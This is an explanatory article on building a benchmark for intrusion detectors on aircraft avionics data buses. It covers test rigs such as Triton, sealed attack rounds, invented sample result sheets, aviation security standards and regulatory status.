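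Triton has real flight management computers and real communication management units, which pass messages between the ground and the aircraft's computers. Software simulates the cockpit display, the radio, the printer and the device that loads software updates. The team also extracted the software from two models of communication unit to run it in an emulator, a program that imitates the original hardware. Researchers can pause an emulated unit and inspect its memory, then repeat the experiment on the real unit to check that the emulator did not cause the result.

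Triton connects avionics units through software. One communication unit can have 48 inputs and 12 outputs, and connecting them by hand through a 300-pin plug is delicate work. In Triton, an adapter reads each 32-bit word from a real unit and passes it to a program, which forwards it to every unit that should receive it, so researchers can rearrange the aircraft's connections without rewiring. Some units won't start until they detect other equipment on the bus, so the simulated units have to imitate that equipment well enough for the real ones to start.

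The virtual wiring doesn't reproduce the electrical signal or its exact timing, and Crow and colleagues warn against using Triton for experiments that depend on either. Their list of Triton's components also doesn't include a flight simulator. An experiment could show that a false flight plan reached the flight management computer, but it would need a model of the aircraft to show how far off course the aircraft then flew.

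Trask and colleagues' rig fills some of these gaps with physical ARINC 429 wiring and a flight simulator, but it connects only two avionics units. The team wants to add more units because an attack can spread from one to another. If a compromised satellite receiver sends a false position to a healthy ground-proximity unit, that unit will send false warnings to the display. A detector that checks only who sent a message would not flag those warnings. A rig with a single link can't reproduce this attack.

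An avionics benchmark would need a combination of the two rigs, and the parts it needs depend on the detector:

| What the detector reads | What the rig must provide |
|---|---|
| Message contents | Real units; virtual wiring is enough |
| Message timing | Real units on a physical bus |
| Voltages | Several real units of the same model, physical wiring and a range of temperatures |
| System calls and hardware counters | The real processor and operating system, because an emulator may change the timing and counts |
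| Altitude, speed and other physical quantities | A flight simulator that reacts to the attack |

The result would apply mainly to aircraft of the 737's generation. Levchenko said that parts for the Boeing 777 and later types are harder to find. Newer aircraft such as the Boeing 787 and Airbus A380 also use an Ethernet-based network, so they would need a separate rig.

### Public attacks and sealed attacks

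Every attack should come with a record of what the attacker could do and what happened. Here is an invented one:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Control of one navigation unit |
| What the attacker can change | The altitude messages that this unit normally sends |
| What the attacker knows | The detector's design, but not its threshold |
| Physical effect | The altitude error grows by 2 feet per second |
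| Time to harm | 150 seconds |
| Subtlety | The baseline's range check misses it |

Where an attack starts matters because industry guidance and detector papers often cover different attacks. RTCA's guidance leaves out sabotage, counterfeit parts and other physical attacks, but the fingerprinting detector for ARINC 429 was designed to detect attackers who tamper with the equipment. A benchmark can include both kinds of attack, but it should never merge their results.

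Attacks can be graded by subtlety as gross, subtle or hidden. A gross attack is one the baseline catches. A subtle attack is one the baseline misses, even though its effect is larger than normal variation. A hidden attack has an effect that stays within normal variation at every moment but does harm as it accumulates. The organisers have to set the baseline before they assign the grades.

A round with 60 attacks for each combination of six families and three grades would have 1,080 attacks. If each took half an hour, including normal operation before and after, a rig running around the clock would finish in 23 days. Catching all 60 attacks in a combination would be evidence that the detection rate for that combination is above 95%, as long as the attacks were independent. Several people should therefore write the attacks and vary their size, starting time and phase of flight.

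A round could then work like this:

1. The organisers publish the development flights, a set of example attacks and the rules.
2. Each team submits one detector with its threshold already set. The organisers store a cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the detector.
3. A separate team makes the sealed attacks. For some of them it knows nothing about the detectors, and for others it has full copies to study.
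4. The organisers run every detector on the sealed attacks and on the reserved flights. Developers get no results until the round is over.
5. The organisers publish recordings of the sealed attacks, which become examples for the next round, and commission new ones.

The organisers should keep testing old detectors in later rounds. Running a detector frozen in the first round against the third round's attacks would measure how well it detects attacks devised years later. No avionics study has measured this. The organisers should also publish each detector's score on the previous round's attacks beside its score on the new ones. A team that gets 98% on the old set and 60% on the new set has probably tuned its detector to the benchmark.

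### Fresh attacks from AI systems

Each round needs new attacks, and AI systems that search software for vulnerabilities might supply some. Jibunoh and colleagues cite Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for vulnerability research, and Anthropic's Mythos model, which found zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems, browsers and software tools. In "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

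None of these results concerns avionics. Triton's emulated communication units would be a sensible place to try such a system, because a researcher could run many copies and restart them after a crash. But the emulation is incomplete. For one of the two models, the team had emulated enough hardware to run the software-loading function but was still working on the input and output processor.

A detector on the data bus can observe an attack only through the messages the attacker sends after breaking in, so new physical effects test it better than new vulnerabilities do. New vulnerabilities are more useful for testing a detector inside the computer, because the break-in itself may change how a program runs.

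If the search finds a flaw in a real unit, the organisers should report it to the manufacturer and wait before publishing anything that would help an attacker. They can still use the flaw in a sealed round and later release the bus recordings without the exploit code.

### Scoring, with a sample result sheet

The organisers should measure processor time on the target computer while the normal flight function runs, and report the longest time per decision as well as the average. An average like AnoMili's can hide an occasional delay that makes the detector drop messages.

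To measure the largest undetected deviation, a benchmark needs to fix the search effort, for example by giving an attack team a full copy of the detector and 40 hours on the rig. The worst attack the team finds is only a lower limit on the possible harm.

The following sheet is for an invented detector that checks message contents and physical quantities. The sheet shows five of the attack groups, with 60 attacks each. The baseline is a list of permitted messages plus a range check.

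| Attack group | Caught | Detection rate supported with 95% confidence | Caught before harm | Caught by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message flooding | 60 | 95% | 60 | 60 |
| Large false readings | 60 | 95% | 60 | 60 |
| False commands | 57 | 88% | 31 | 12 |
| Altered flight plans | 54 | 81% | 48 | 9 |
| Slow sensor drift | 6 | 4% | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 237 of 300 | | 205 of 300 | 141 of 300 |

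The same detector ran on 12,000 hours of attack-free flights:

| Season | Flight hours | False alarms | Upper bound per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 3,000 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Summer | 3,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Autumn | 3,000 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Winter | 3,000 | 14 | 7.3 |

The remaining entries, also invented, cover the other measurements:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Equipment faults that raised an attack alarm | 31 of 40 |
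| Jammed flights that raised an attack alarm | 5 of 20 |
| Largest undetected altitude error found in 40 hours of search | 45 metres after ten minutes |
| Longest time for one decision on the target computer | 0.4 milliseconds |
| Memory | 14 megabytes |

A vendor could quote several true percentages from this sheet. The detector caught 79% of all the attacks, or 96% excluding slow drift. It caught 68% before they caused harm. If it caught every attack the baseline caught, it also caught 96 of the 159 that the baseline missed, or 60%, which is the best measure of the benefit of the extra complexity.

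An airline might reasonably let this detector write to a maintenance log, but the winter false alarms and the 31 misread faults are good reasons to keep it out of the cockpit for now. The detector caught 57 of 60 false commands, but nearly half of those alarms came too late, so a developer should work on the delay first.

### What aviation standards and rules ask for

RTCA, a US standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publish matching security guidance under different numbers. The main documents in late 2026 are:

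| Subject | US and European number | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|
| Security process for aircraft certification | DO-326B / ED-202B | ED-202B, late 2024 |
| Methods for carrying out that process | DO-356A / ED-203A | ED-203A, June 2018 |
| Managing security events | DO-392 / ED-206 | ED-206, June 2022; DO-392, June 2023 |

The two bodies describe these documents as setting out processes, not a performance test for detectors. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), which replaced a 2014 edition, adds data requirements and compliance objectives to deal with deliberate electronic interference. EUROCAE (2018) presents ED-203A as guidance on carrying out the activities in that process. EUROCAE's *ED-202B DO-326B Airworthiness Security* listed a change to ED-203A as a draft due in September 2025. But Papageorgiou (2026) reports in *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical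 Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* that a new clarification document still referred to ED-203A in July 2026. Papageorgiou adds that EASA, the European regulator, recognises the older ED-202A in its guidance on acceptable ways to comply.

The guidance on security events is the most relevant to detection. In it, RTCA notes that relatively few security functions on today's aircraft work in real time, and names real-time detection as the first capability to develop. It calls declaring an anomaly to be an attack "a difficult problem" and warns that information a pilot can't act on only adds to the workload. Both points support counting false alarms and testing faults separately from attacks, though RTCA's published introduction gives no figure for either. EUROCAE's WG-72 SG-3 lists a revision of the European edition for March 2027, which would be a good opportunity to add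 a test.

The regulations are moving slowly. In August 2024 the FAA proposed permanent cybersecurity standards for large aircraft, to replace the special conditions it now writes for individual designs. Flying's *FAA Proposes New Cybersecurity Standards for Aircraft* reports that manufacturers would have to assess the risks and address the vulnerabilities they found. By 1 June 2026 the FAA had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), updated on 15 September, lists no final rule for these standards.

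European rules for large aircraft have required manufacturers to identify, assess and mitigate security risks since 2020, as *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* (2024) explains. Part-IS, a newer set of rules, covers how aviation organisations and authorities manage information security. According to Mondaq's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*, organisations have 18 months from 22 February 2026, until August 2027, to comply fully. EASA's *Part-IS proportional implementation* (2026) provides guidelines for applying the rules. An airline could comply by managing its risks well without knowing the detection rate of a device on its aircraft.

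The US process already has a place for benchmark results. According to a July 2026 GAO report, an applicant gives the FAA a risk assessment, builds a prototype aircraft and tests whether the protections work. The FAA approves the test plan and reviews the results. If an applicant relied on a detector to reduce a risk, its test plan could include a result sheet from a sealed round. The FAA could then ask whether the attacks in that round matched the threats in the risk assessment.

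### Obstacles to building it

Airlines and manufacturers may refuse to release recordings. Stan and colleagues couldn't describe the military system behind their real logs. A benchmark can get around this by having an airline run the frozen detectors on its own computers and release only the alarm counts, the flight hours and the labels. Outsiders couldn't check those labels, so an independent auditor would need access to the recordings from a random sample of flights.

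The sealed attacks raise a similar conflict. Other researchers need to check them for traces of the attack tool, but details of an attack on an aircraft in service can help a criminal. Publishing recordings after each round is a compromise. Researchers can look for traces in the messages without getting the tool, but they can't rerun the attack on another rig to see whether the result holds.

Cost will probably limit how many aircraft types a benchmark can cover. Second-hand 737 units are easy to find, but the Triton team also needed an expensive power supply, because many avionics units run on 400-hertz current. The team destroyed a transformer by supplying current at too low a frequency, and spent many hours trying to build a bus adapter before giving up and buying one. A shared rig would spare other teams these mistakes, and a university could run the message tests on virtual wiring before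 anyone paid for time on the full rig.

Keeping the attacks secret and renewing them makes it harder to tune a detector to the benchmark, but not impossible. If the same people write the attacks every year, developers will learn their habits, such as preferring attacks during the climb or always changing one sensor at a time. The organisers should replace at least some of the attack writers each round. They should also limit how many versions one company can submit under different names, because the best of 20 versions can look good by luck.

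### What the benchmark could not verify

A sealed attack is new to the detector, but the benchmark team can only build attacks that the test rig supports. If the rig has no satellite radio, the benchmark can't include attacks through one. A real attacker can also spend two years on a single aircraft type, while a benchmark team has a few weeks for more than a thousand attacks. The results therefore wouldn't measure the share of future zero-day attacks that the detector will catch.

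The benchmark would also miss attacks that only copy data or that activate only after the test. An attacker could also have tampered with a second-hand unit before the organisers bought it. The detector would then learn the tampered behaviour as normal, and the organisers would label it as normal.

The test flights can't establish very low false-alarm rates either. Twelve thousand hours without a false alarm support only a rate below one in 4,000 hours, and a detector would need a far lower rate before it could disconnect a sensor by itself. The benchmark also wouldn't show what pilots do after an alarm. RTCA notes that pilots receive little or no training in aircraft information security, so a correct warning with two minutes to spare may still not help them. Researchers would have to test pilots' responses by giving crews both real and false alarms in a simulator.
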